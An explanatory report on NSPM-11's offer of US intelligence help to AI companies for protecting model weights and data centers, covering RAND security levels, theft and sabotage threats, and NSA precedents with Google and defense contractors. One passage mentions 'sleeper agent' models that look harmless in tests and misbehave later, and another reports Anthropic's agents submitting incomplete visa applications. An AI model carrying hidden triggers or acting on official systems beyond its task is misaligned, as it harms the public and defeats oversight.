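# How US intelligence agencies could help AI companies secure their data centers

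## Why AI data centers are targets for spies, and who could help defend them

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They train and run those models in data centers, large buildings that hold thousands of specialized chips and the networking, power and cooling equipment the chips need. The models are stored there as files, and a foreign government could gain a great deal by copying or tampering with some of them. Its intelligence service may be far better at breaking in than a company's security team is at stopping it. US intelligence agencies have long experience countering such services. In a June 2026 memorandum (NSPM-11), the president told these agencies, the Pentagon and the Energy Department to offer help to AI companies that want it.

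### What a thief or a saboteur gains

The most valuable files hold a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas a finished model can produce about 750 words for less than half a cent. A thief would still need chips and a description of the model's architecture, though RAND thought the weights themselves might reveal the architecture. A thief could also remove the safety training that a company adds before release, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights.

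The size of a frontier model's weights helps defenders. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that the weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and a covert transfer is harder to hide. Algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, lack this protection because they can fit in a few lines of code.

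A rival can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. Meserole (2026) described this "adversarial distillation" to a House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape*. Guards and locked server rooms don't prevent it. But the public can't question a model that a company hasn't released, so a foreign developer would most likely have to steal it.

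Unreleased models are also the ones governments have most reason to worry about. They include the next public releases, still in testing, and specialized systems that help the company's own researchers. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argued that China could use stolen models in cyber operations, speed up its own AI research, and distill them into smaller models that need fewer of the advanced chips that US export controls restrict. American officials might then learn that a capability existed only after someone had used it against them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, adds that companies keep some internal models without safeguards, for testing, and that outsiders examine such models little or not at all.

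In August 2026, for example, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it does not intend to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The blogger Zvi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers to invited users. A thief who stole only the models that Anthropic offers to users would not have obtained the one that scored higher on this test.

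A saboteur could tamper with a model that the company continues to use. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models, which appear harmless in tests and misbehave later, and The Cipher Brief warned that China could plant such behavior in systems meant for US infrastructure or defense. Thiergart argued that once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, a company that loses weeks or months to sabotage might never catch up. Tampering that only lowers a model's performance, she added, could go unnoticed while it wastes computing power. Her argument depends on a forecast of how fast automated research will progress, but physical damage to a data center or its equipment would be a serious loss even if that forecast is wrong.

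### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

Most discussion of the subject uses terms from the RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. The vectors include unpatched software, stolen passwords, tampered supplies, bribed employees and armed break-ins. RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and estimated how feasible each attack was for each class on a scale of one to five. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal gangs but feasible for states, so a company that plans only against criminals may not have considered them.

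The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | One of its measures, in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every target at random | Staff need a second proof of identity besides a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | The weights stay on servers, and nobody keeps a copy on a laptop |
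| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Authorized staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network, and everyone who enters has a supervisor |

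RAND offered these lists as a rough guide and warned against treating them as a complete standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also left sabotage out of the study, so a data center could rate well for protection against theft and still be easy to disable.

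Up to SL4, companies can do much of the work themselves or with their suppliers. For example, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that the next step should be confidential computing, hardware that keeps data and models encrypted or isolated while in use, even from the machine's operator. It was not ready for production in mid-2024, but making it ready is a job for industry. RAND, however, called SL5 "currently not possible" and judged that the full set of measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". In RAND's view, no product on the market lets a company defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state.

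RAND did not design the assistance, because it limited its study to what companies can do. But its evidence suggests that companies would need help, because they cannot test their defenses against attacks they have never heard of. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND listed a few attack methods because several experts vouched for them, without public proof that anyone had used them.

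Anthropic (2026) also quoted the verdict in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. It used the verdict to illustrate that one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards alone. The point is fair, and it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was replacing its earlier commitments with ones it considered more realistic.

### How well companies defend themselves now

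Estimates of where the companies stand come from people close to the industry, and none rests on a published audit. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working toward SL5, guessed from her own dealings with frontier companies that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4 and a few well behind. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies broadly at SL3, also with little proof. The essay mentions some SL4-type measures at Anthropic, along with two lapses there. In March 2026 the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, and in April outsiders reportedly reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. These lapses show carelessness, but they are little evidence of how well the company protects its model weights.

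Anthropic's own documents are consistent with an estimate of about SL3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures that Anthropic designed against non-state attackers. In the same month, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders under a state's control. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic now hopes to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights, but says it cannot promise a given level of protection against future ones. Its monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog's commentary on the company's report of that name.

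The roadmap records movement toward the top level. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 19 it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not built comparable physical protection, and it added the physical security of data centers to a set of goals due in July 2027. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, estimates that the companies are at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5. The prototype is a reason to treat that estimate as uncertain, though a trial environment is still far from a working data center.

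*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the fullest public account of security at the data centers themselves. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. They found that physical security was strict in some places and nearly absent in others. Many essential components come mostly or only from China, and some take years to arrive, which creates openings for tampering and makes damage slow to repair. A former special forces operator thought an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, and the site's security lead estimated that getting it running again would take at least six months. The brothers also described companies that put speed before security. They concluded that hostile states' methods are more advanced than data-center builders and AI companies can know.

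Some of this evidence is hard to verify. The brothers spoke to more than 100 people, most of whom they do not name, and visited one data center, in November 2024, with former special forces and intelligence personnel. They sensibly blacked out the details of the attacks, so outsiders cannot check the cost or the length of the outage. Perrigo's TIME article on the findings, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, adds two incidents that the brothers had heard about, a theft of intellectual property from an AI data center and a failed attempt to disable another, but names neither company. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about weaknesses at AI labs "appear outdated". Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed with the general picture and said Chinese attackers badly outmatch the companies' defenders.

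The supply-chain problem and the lack of common rules are the better-supported findings. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, also found no security standard written for AI data centers. The evidence is much weaker for the brothers' boldest claim, that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. They cite hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer accused of taking trade secrets, and the theft of a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These cases prove that China is interested and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has a foothold in every company.

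### What the agencies can do that a company cannot

Companies already pool some of what they know. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. The members see what happens on their own systems. They cannot lawfully tap an attacker's communications or break into an attacker's computers to see what is coming. Six government bodies have powers or experience that fill part of this gap:

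- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, so it may learn of an operation while the attackers are still preparing it. It also defends the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits sources abroad, who may know which company or employee a foreign service has picked out.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) hunts spies inside the United States. With a court's permission it can search a suspect's home or tap a phone, where an employer can do little more than investigate its own systems and dismiss the person.
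- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) leads the intelligence agencies, brings their findings together and sets government-wide policy on security clearances, which no company can grant.
- The Energy Department oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and has decades of experience in keeping research secret from states. It also supports a program that shares cyber threat information with electricity companies, which The Cipher Brief proposed as a model for AI.
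- The Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, clears contractors' staff and inspects their premises for classified work. Its Cyber Command can disrupt hackers' networks abroad.

However, RAND counted several US intelligence agencies among the organizations that had suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. The agencies' security practices may also suit AI companies badly. Thiergart considered government clearances too slow for the industry and strict limits on sharing information internally too damaging to its research, and she noted that many of its technical staff are not US citizens.

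No agency has the job of leading the defense. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) attributes this to data centers' lack of a "critical infrastructure" designation, the legal status that gives a sector such as energy a responsible federal agency. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warned that security guidance from the NSA would succeed only if the FBI's counterintelligence division cooperated. The agencies also depend on the companies to give them access. Harris and Harris observe that US agencies do not spy on American companies, while China's services feel free to, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government does.

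## The June 2026 presidential memorandum on security partnerships with AI companies

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, mainly to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Most of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals with how the government buys, tests and uses AI. The offer of help to AI companies is limited to section 4(c), a three-sentence paragraph containing an order to form partnerships, a list of what they may include, and a request that agencies coordinate.

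### What the clause requires of the agencies

The order goes to four officials: the secretary of defense (whom the administration calls the secretary of war), the secretary of energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA. They must consult the president's science and technology adviser and act "through the AI Security Center", an NSA unit. The wording is unclear about whether all four must work through the center or only the NSA's director.

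Trump put none of the four in charge, and the agencies need to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". A company could therefore hear from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA separately about the same weakness. The clause also leaves out the FBI and the CIA, although Trump addressed the memorandum to their directors, among others. The DNI could bring them in, and would probably need the FBI for any work against spies inside a company.

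Section 4(c) gave the agencies 120 days from the signing, until October 3, 2026, to "develop partnerships", which could mean anything from a first conversation to a signed contract. Trump set no minimum number of partnerships and asked for no report, so the agencies could meet the deadline without writing anything that an outsider would see. He was stricter about some other tasks with the same deadline. For example, agencies had to send the White House a strategy that included basic security practices for the government's own AI systems.

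The word "willing" means each company can choose whether to take part. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes the partnerships as an offer. The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients that the partnerships were voluntary in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The clause does not stop a company from accepting one kind of help and declining another.

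The memorandum is less clear about which companies qualify. The partnerships are meant to protect "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", a phrase it does not define, so a chip designer or a cloud provider might be as eligible as OpenAI. The only threat named in the clause is distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. The White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in April (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). An agency could carry out the order just by helping a company spot customers who were distilling its model, which would not make the data center that holds the weights any safer.

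### Six forms of help

The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, so agencies can choose among them or offer something else. The memorandum gives no examples. At an AI company, the help might look like this:

- Sharing threat intelligence: The NSA might learn from intercepted messages that foreign hackers plan to reach a company through one of its software suppliers. It could pass on the supplier's name and the internet addresses that the hackers use, and the company would search its records for them. To protect its source, the NSA might withhold how it knows or speak only to staff with security clearances.
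- Joint AI red-team exercises: Government hackers and the company's security staff could agree on limits and then try to copy a set of dummy weights out of a working data center. AI companies also use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model give dangerous answers, however, and the memorandum does not specify which kind it means. An exercise of that second kind would leave the data center untested.
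- Help with personnel vetting: Before an engineer gets access to unreleased weights, an agency could check the person's foreign contacts against records that an employer cannot see. The memorandum does not settle how much the agency could tell the employer, or whether it would check foreign citizens.
- Joint security research: Engineers from the company and a national laboratory could build a device that limits how fast data leaves the servers, and then attack it. The laboratory could try secret methods that the company has never encountered.
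- Physical and cyber security of data centers: Government specialists could walk through a site with its operator, look for ways to cut the power or cooling, and test the computers that control them. AI companies rent much of their computing power, so the owner of the building might have to be willing too.
- Technical support like that for the "Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the Pentagon with weapons and other equipment: The NSA already offers these contractors cybersecurity services. Under the clause, an AI company could receive similar support even if it sells nothing to the military.

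The research item depends most on terms the memorandum leaves undefined. It covers "joint security research and development (R&D) that the private sector cannot undertake alone". A company might lack the money, the legal powers or the knowledge of secret attacks that the work requires, and each of these would call for a different program. Trump did not define which research qualifies or choose anyone to decide. He also did not specify who would own the resulting inventions, whether rival companies could use them or whether the researchers could publish.

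The memorandum provides no money for any of the six. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means with whatever funds Congress gives them. Red-team exercises and warnings about hackers might fit into an existing budget, but a multiyear research program probably would not.

### What companies owe in return

Section 4(c) places no duty on companies. A partner does not have to reach a particular security level, report a theft, admit inspectors or give the agencies access to its models. The memorandum also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that asked for help and did not get it would have no legal remedy.

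Other parts of the memorandum do impose requirements, but only on companies that sell AI to the government. For example, agencies must cancel contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. These requirements mostly concern the government's control over the AI it uses, and a supplier could meet them while leaving its model weights poorly protected.

In practice, the agencies may still expect something in return for their help. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, took this view in a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He observed that the government depends on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. It therefore offers companies lucrative contracts, security research and threat intelligence, and puts the penalties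 in the contracts. If he is right, the government provides security help partly to keep the companies cooperative.

Crowell & Moring raised a similar concern about another part of the memorandum, a planned reserve of outside AI experts the government could call on. The firm wondered whether anyone who does business with the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies would be informally expected to take part. The same could happen with security partnerships, which is a reason to watch how agencies use the clause, though so far this is only a possibility.

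Section 2(a) of the memorandum also contains an instruction to form "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. Its stated aim is to make the newest models available to government staff "without delay". The instruction covers the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a security role. Government Executive reported that Trump had called on agencies such as the FBI and the DNI's office to form these relationships. Both belong to that group, but section 2(a) names neither.

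Closer contact could still help protect companies. A security chief who already knows an FBI agent has someone to call about a suspicious employee. Section 4(e) separately directs the DNI to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Analysts doing that work might recognize a stolen American model inside a Chinese product. The section provides for sharing findings with "allies and partners" but does not mention warning the company whose model was stolen.

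### How it differs from the memorandum it replaced

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024, and canceled its accompanying guidance. In a fact sheet, the White House objected to "ideological mandates" in NSM-25 and blamed the earlier memorandum for making the government dependent on single suppliers. Neither objection concerns the security of AI companies.

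The clearest change for the companies is which officials they deal with. Under Biden, according to Nguyen, companies voluntarily submitted frontier models for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards body in the Commerce Department. Trump's memorandum moves testing for national security uses to the security agencies and assigns the new partnerships to the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA. He did not address it to the commerce secretary. The security agencies know far more about hostile states than a standards body does, so they are better placed to help against the most capable attackers. But a company used to civilian testers may be warier of letting a spy agency see its defenses.

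In the companion essay, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz found "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda. He was looking at military use and accountability, so his finding does not necessarily extend to the protection of companies. His main doubt was whether people would trust this White House to carry out the memorandum. That doubt also applies to section 4(c), because a voluntary offer works only if companies trust the people who make it.

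### What the agencies are known to have done

No partnership under section 4(c) had become public by early December 2026, two months after the deadline. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the agencies had no duty to announce one and a company might not want to advertise that it needed help. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex could contain instructions that the public version lacks.

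The lack of a public announcement is weak evidence that no partnership exists, because this White House has withdrawn news of cooperation with AI companies after publishing it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, reached agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had also updated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House later told CAISI to delete the announcement of the three new agreements and to stop communicating with the public, according to a report carried by the television station KEYT. The agreements predate NSPM-11 and concern testing, so they are not examples of its partnerships.

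In August there were reports of "secret safety measures", as Tucker (2026) called them in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. On August 4 White House officials met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss how the government would review frontier models before release. The White House did not plan to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, from the research group AI Now Institute, reported that only the participating companies would see them.

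These measures came from a different order, which Trump had signed on June 2. Semafor reported that the order asks companies to submit their most powerful models to the government 30 days before release. The NSA must also develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack, and Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the developers may never learn the results. Such tests measure what a model could do to other people's computers, so they don't show whether a thief could copy the model from the company's own.

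The unpublished details might include rules on protecting model weights, but nobody outside the process can check. Semafor's columnist doubted that the government was hiding much. He thought the government had not yet worked out how to evaluate the models, and that the secrecy made the framework look more finished than it was.

Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). So the NSA had a prominent role in testing companies' models five weeks before the deadline in section 4(c), but it is not public whether the agency was also helping to protect them.

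In October, after the deadline, the NSA's center joined NIST and other agencies in issuing advice on how to prepare for and manage AI-related incidents, under its new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). Any organization can read this general advice, but a partnership would give a company help with its own systems.

The FBI's role became more formal in November, when the Justice Department announced an AI task force that includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The task force's purposes include protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states, and it is the department's main contact for the White House's own task force. Its listed work is mostly law enforcement, such as coordinating investigations and setting priorities for prosecutors. This work may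 deter or punish some thieves, but it does not make data centers harder to enter.

In the best-documented case of cooperation since the deadline, AI companies helped the government. The case became public on December 2. The companies had privately warned officials about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An official declined to name the companies. The NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed the findings with the companies and concluded that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

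So AI companies and the NSA can work together on a sensitive problem and keep the details private. The discovery is also a new reason to protect the companies, because thieves might steal any code-breaking methods the labs find, as CBS News pointed out in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The agencies said they were bringing AI developers together with cloud providers and chip makers to strengthen the country's digital systems. The published accounts do not mention securing the developers' own data centers, but if the work extends to them, it would come close to what section 4(c) describes.

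### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he wants the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

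Clayton is also one of the four officials who must develop the partnerships in section 4(c), and Michael works for another, so both are well placed to find out what the agencies have done. But the task force's published assignment is to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Under its charter, the task force must also review how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents, and suggest how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

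The task force held its first official meeting on October 15. It agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among other subjects, and did not discuss new laws or rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael would build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). Officials could use such a system to learn of attempted thefts they would otherwise miss, but it would help the company only if they responded with useful information or assistance.

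So far the leaders have talked mostly about harm that AI systems do to others. In tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. Clayton cited the case on October 17, when he said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). He was considering making incident reports mandatory. That would go further than NSPM-11, which has no reporting provision for companies, but a company could report every incident and still have weak defenses.

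The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027. According to MeriTalk, the task force began with Trump's announcement, and 120 days from then is February 1. Stan counts the 120 days from October 15, when the group adopted its charter, which would make the deadline February 12. Neither account mentions the section 4(c) partnerships among the subjects the recommendations must cover.

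## Two earlier cases of NSA help to companies: Google in 2010 and defense contractors in 2011

The NSA helped companies with their security long before NSPM-11, usually without publicity, but two cases became public in some detail. In 2010 Google asked the agency for help after a break-in from China, and the two reportedly made a joint research agreement. In 2011 the Pentagon began using secret NSA data to screen defense contractors' internet traffic. The memorandum lists both joint research and threat intelligence, so these cases give some idea of what AI companies could expect.

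### Google's request after Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, engineers at Google began to suspect that hackers in China had reached private Gmail accounts, including those of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers had also reached the system that lets people sign in to many Google services at once, according to *Google's secret NSA alliance*, by the journalist Shane Harris (2014). Google traced the stolen data to a server in Taiwan and found evidence that the same campaign, which became known as Operation Aurora, had hit nearly three dozen other companies, including Adobe, Yahoo and the weapons maker Northrop Grumman.

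Google announced the attack on January 12, 2010, and also alerted the FBI and the NSA. The FBI could investigate the break-in as a crime, but the NSA needed Google's permission to help.

Nakashima reported in the Washington Post (*Google to enlist NSA to help it ward off cyberattacks*, 2010) that Google had approached the NSA shortly after the attacks. Her unnamed sources said the two sides were still finalizing a deal. Harris, writing four years later and also relying on unnamed sources, described the terms differently.

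| | Nakashima | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA would give | A check of Google's hardware and software for weaknesses, and advice on the hackers' methods and skill | A similar check, intelligence about foreign hackers, and help in tracing past break-ins to their source |
| What Google would give | Possibly the types of malicious code it had found | Information about the traffic on its networks |
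| What Google would withhold | Users' searches and email, and proprietary data about what the hackers took | The content of users' email |

The biggest difference is in what Google would share. Samples of malicious code reveal something about the hackers, but information about traffic could also reveal a good deal about Google's users. Google and the NSA declined to comment to Nakashima, and no official account has settled the point.

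Harris also suspects that the NSA and Google built a device or technique for detecting intrusions into Google's networks, partly because an NSA spokeswoman referred to "tailored solutions". But she was describing the agency's work with companies in general, and the solutions she meant were for the Pentagon and other national security customers, so her statement is weak evidence that the NSA built anything with Google.

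Google more clearly benefited from a classified briefing. Soon after the announcement, the government gave Google's cofounder Sergey Brin a temporary security clearance so he could attend, according to Harris. There he could learn that government analysts blamed a unit of the Chinese army. The NSA had offered such clearances to executives since 2008, some for a single day, but the executives had to promise not to disclose anything they heard. Those who kept that promise could hardly tell their engineers what to look for, although they could ask them to search more thoroughly.

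These briefings still led to action sometimes. In 2010 NSA officials warned computer makers about a flaw that could let a hacker make a computer useless. The chief executives already knew about the flaw but ordered a fix after the warning, which seems to have given them a reason to act more than new information.

Google also took a risk, because a company that shows the NSA its weaknesses has to trust the agency's defenders not to share them with its spies. Harris reports that the NSA pays some companies not to fix weaknesses in their products, so that it can use them for spying. By the time of the agreement, Google had already spent a year in Prism, the program through which the NSA obtains users' data from internet companies. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart had also tapped the links between Google's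 data centers.

### How a cooperative research agreement works

The arrangement with Google was a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, according to a person briefed on it who spoke to the New York Times (*Google Asks Spy Agency for Help With Inquiry Into Cyberattacks*, 2010). A CRADA is a written contract under which a company and a government agency work together on a specific project. Congress wanted such agreements to help turn government technology into commercial products. Harris traces them to a 1980 law, and the Times to a 1986 law that amended it.

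Harris describes the usual terms. The government doesn't pay the company, but it can cover the research costs and lend its staff and facilities. Each side can keep the results private until it chooses to disclose them. The company gets exclusive patent rights to whatever the two sides design, and the government can use any information the work produces.

An AI company and the NSA could use a CRADA for joint research under NSPM-11, for example on a device that limits how fast data leaves a server. The agreement would settle some questions that the memorandum leaves open, such as who owns the invention. However, exclusive patent rights could stop the company's rivals from using the invention. That might suit the company, but it would be bad for a government that wants every frontier model protected.

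A CRADA can also be drafted quickly, though agreeing on its terms can take weeks. The NSA's general counsel had drafted the agreement within 24 hours of Google's announcement, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research group. Nakashima reported that the two sides were still negotiating three weeks later, which her sources attributed to the sensitivity of the partnership. An AI company that waited until after a theft to negotiate could face a similar delay, so it would do better to agree on terms beforehand.

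### EPIC's lawsuit and the secrecy of NSA partnerships

On February 4, 2010, EPIC used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NSA for any agreement with Google on cybersecurity, and for communications about Google's failure to encrypt Gmail and some other services by default. The Act gives the public a right to see government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records. Lawyers call this a "Glomar response", after a ship about which the CIA once gave the same answer.

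EPIC sued in September 2010 and lost the following July. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2011), the US District Court for the District of Columbia relied on a 1959 law that lets the NSA withhold information about its functions and activities. The agency argued that even admitting to a relationship with Google would reveal whether it thought the attack mattered for government systems. The judge found this plausible. He also held that only an official disclosure, not press reports about the agreement, could oblige the NSA to say anything.

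In May 2012 the appeals court agreed. It said that a relationship with "any private company" counts as an NSA activity, according to the Department of Justice's *Summaries of New Decisions* (2012). The law protects even a company's unsolicited messages to the agency from disclosure. The court worried that disclosure might discourage companies from contacting the NSA.

Overman, Greenspahn and Robbins (2012) explained in *DC Circuit FOIA Ruling Extends Unique Non-Disclosure Rights of Intelligence Agencies* that ordinary business secrets had much weaker protection at the time. A company that wanted an agency to withhold its confidential information generally had to show that release would probably cause it substantial competitive harm. The agency also had to go through the records and release whatever was not confidential, whereas the NSA could refuse a request without searching its files.

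Chazen (2014), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, accepted the legal basis for the ruling but thought the ruling was too broad. He expected it to help agencies and companies work together against cyber threats, but also to make it harder for the public to trust companies with personal data. Both effects would apply to AI companies. An AI company that asks the NSA for help can expect the agency to keep the request secret, and outsiders will find it very hard to learn whether the help was useful.

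The secrecy may not extend to every partnership under NSPM-11. The 1959 law protects the NSA, so a records request to the Energy Department about its own work with AI companies might have a better chance. EPIC had more success when it sued the Department of Homeland Security for records of the defense-contractor pilot. EPIC says it obtained documents that named a presidential directive as one source of authority for the program.

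### How the 2011 pilot screened contractors' traffic

The Pentagon started the pilot in May 2011 because hackers had been stealing from the companies that design its weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said in the Pentagon's article *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* that the losses included data on aircraft electronics, satellite communications and network security. The pilot used "signatures", which are patterns that help identify an attack, such as a distinctive piece of code from a known spying program or a sequence of suspicious behavior on a network.

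The screening worked in four steps:

1. The NSA drew up signatures from what it had learned about foreign hackers through intelligence work.
2. Internet carriers received the classified signatures. The Washington Post identified the carriers as AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink, according to Dark Reading's *DOD expanding contractor cybersecurity program*.
3. The carriers loaded the signatures onto systems they already had. Some of them were already filtering customers' traffic with their own threat data, as The Washington Post's *NSA allies with Internet carriers to thwart cyber attacks against defense firms* noted.
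4. The carriers compared the traffic flowing to each contractor with the signatures and filtered out what matched. The contractors reportedly included Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which Aurora had also hit.

Officials told the Post that the government did not directly monitor the contractors' networks under this arrangement, according to a passage quoted in NNSquad's *Major carriers ally with NSA to monitor Internet traffic threat signatures*. EPIC described the pilot as a program to monitor all traffic passing through certain carriers to the contractors. Both descriptions can be true, because the carriers scanned the traffic using the NSA's data.

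### What the evaluation found

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Lynn called the signatures a "special sauce" and claimed that the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions. That count may include intrusions that the carriers or contractors would have stopped without the NSA, for example because a carrier's own list already included the same malicious code.

A Carnegie Mellon University study commissioned by the Defense Department came closer to answering that question. The department shared it with Congress in January 2012 but did not release it publicly. Benton's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* summarizes the fullest account of the study, a Washington Post article. The researchers found that carriers could be trusted with the NSA's data and that the pilot could work without direct government monitoring. But in the early stages the signatures were "stale when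 deployed". In many cases they also failed to stop intrusions that the companies could not have blocked themselves. Companies with less mature defenses could benefit most.

The summary gives no figures and does not explain how the researchers tested the signatures, so it is hard to judge how large the shortfall was. Some of the problems may have been early ones typical of a new program, since the researchers criticized how the Pentagon had carried out the pilot but thought it had demonstrated the basic concept. Still, their criticism is more believable because the Pentagon was paying for the study and had an interest in a favorable result.

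The Pentagon decided to expand the program without waiting for the study. Lynn had already announced that it would extend to the whole defense industry and to other critical infrastructure. Participation would remain voluntary.

### What AI companies could learn from the two cases

The NSA helped Google after a break-in, which could be too late for an AI company. Google could change its password system once it knew that hackers had reached it, but an AI company cannot change a thief's copy of its weights. The NSA could still help find out how the thief got in and whether other companies were at risk. But to prevent the theft, it would have to check the company's defenses beforehand.

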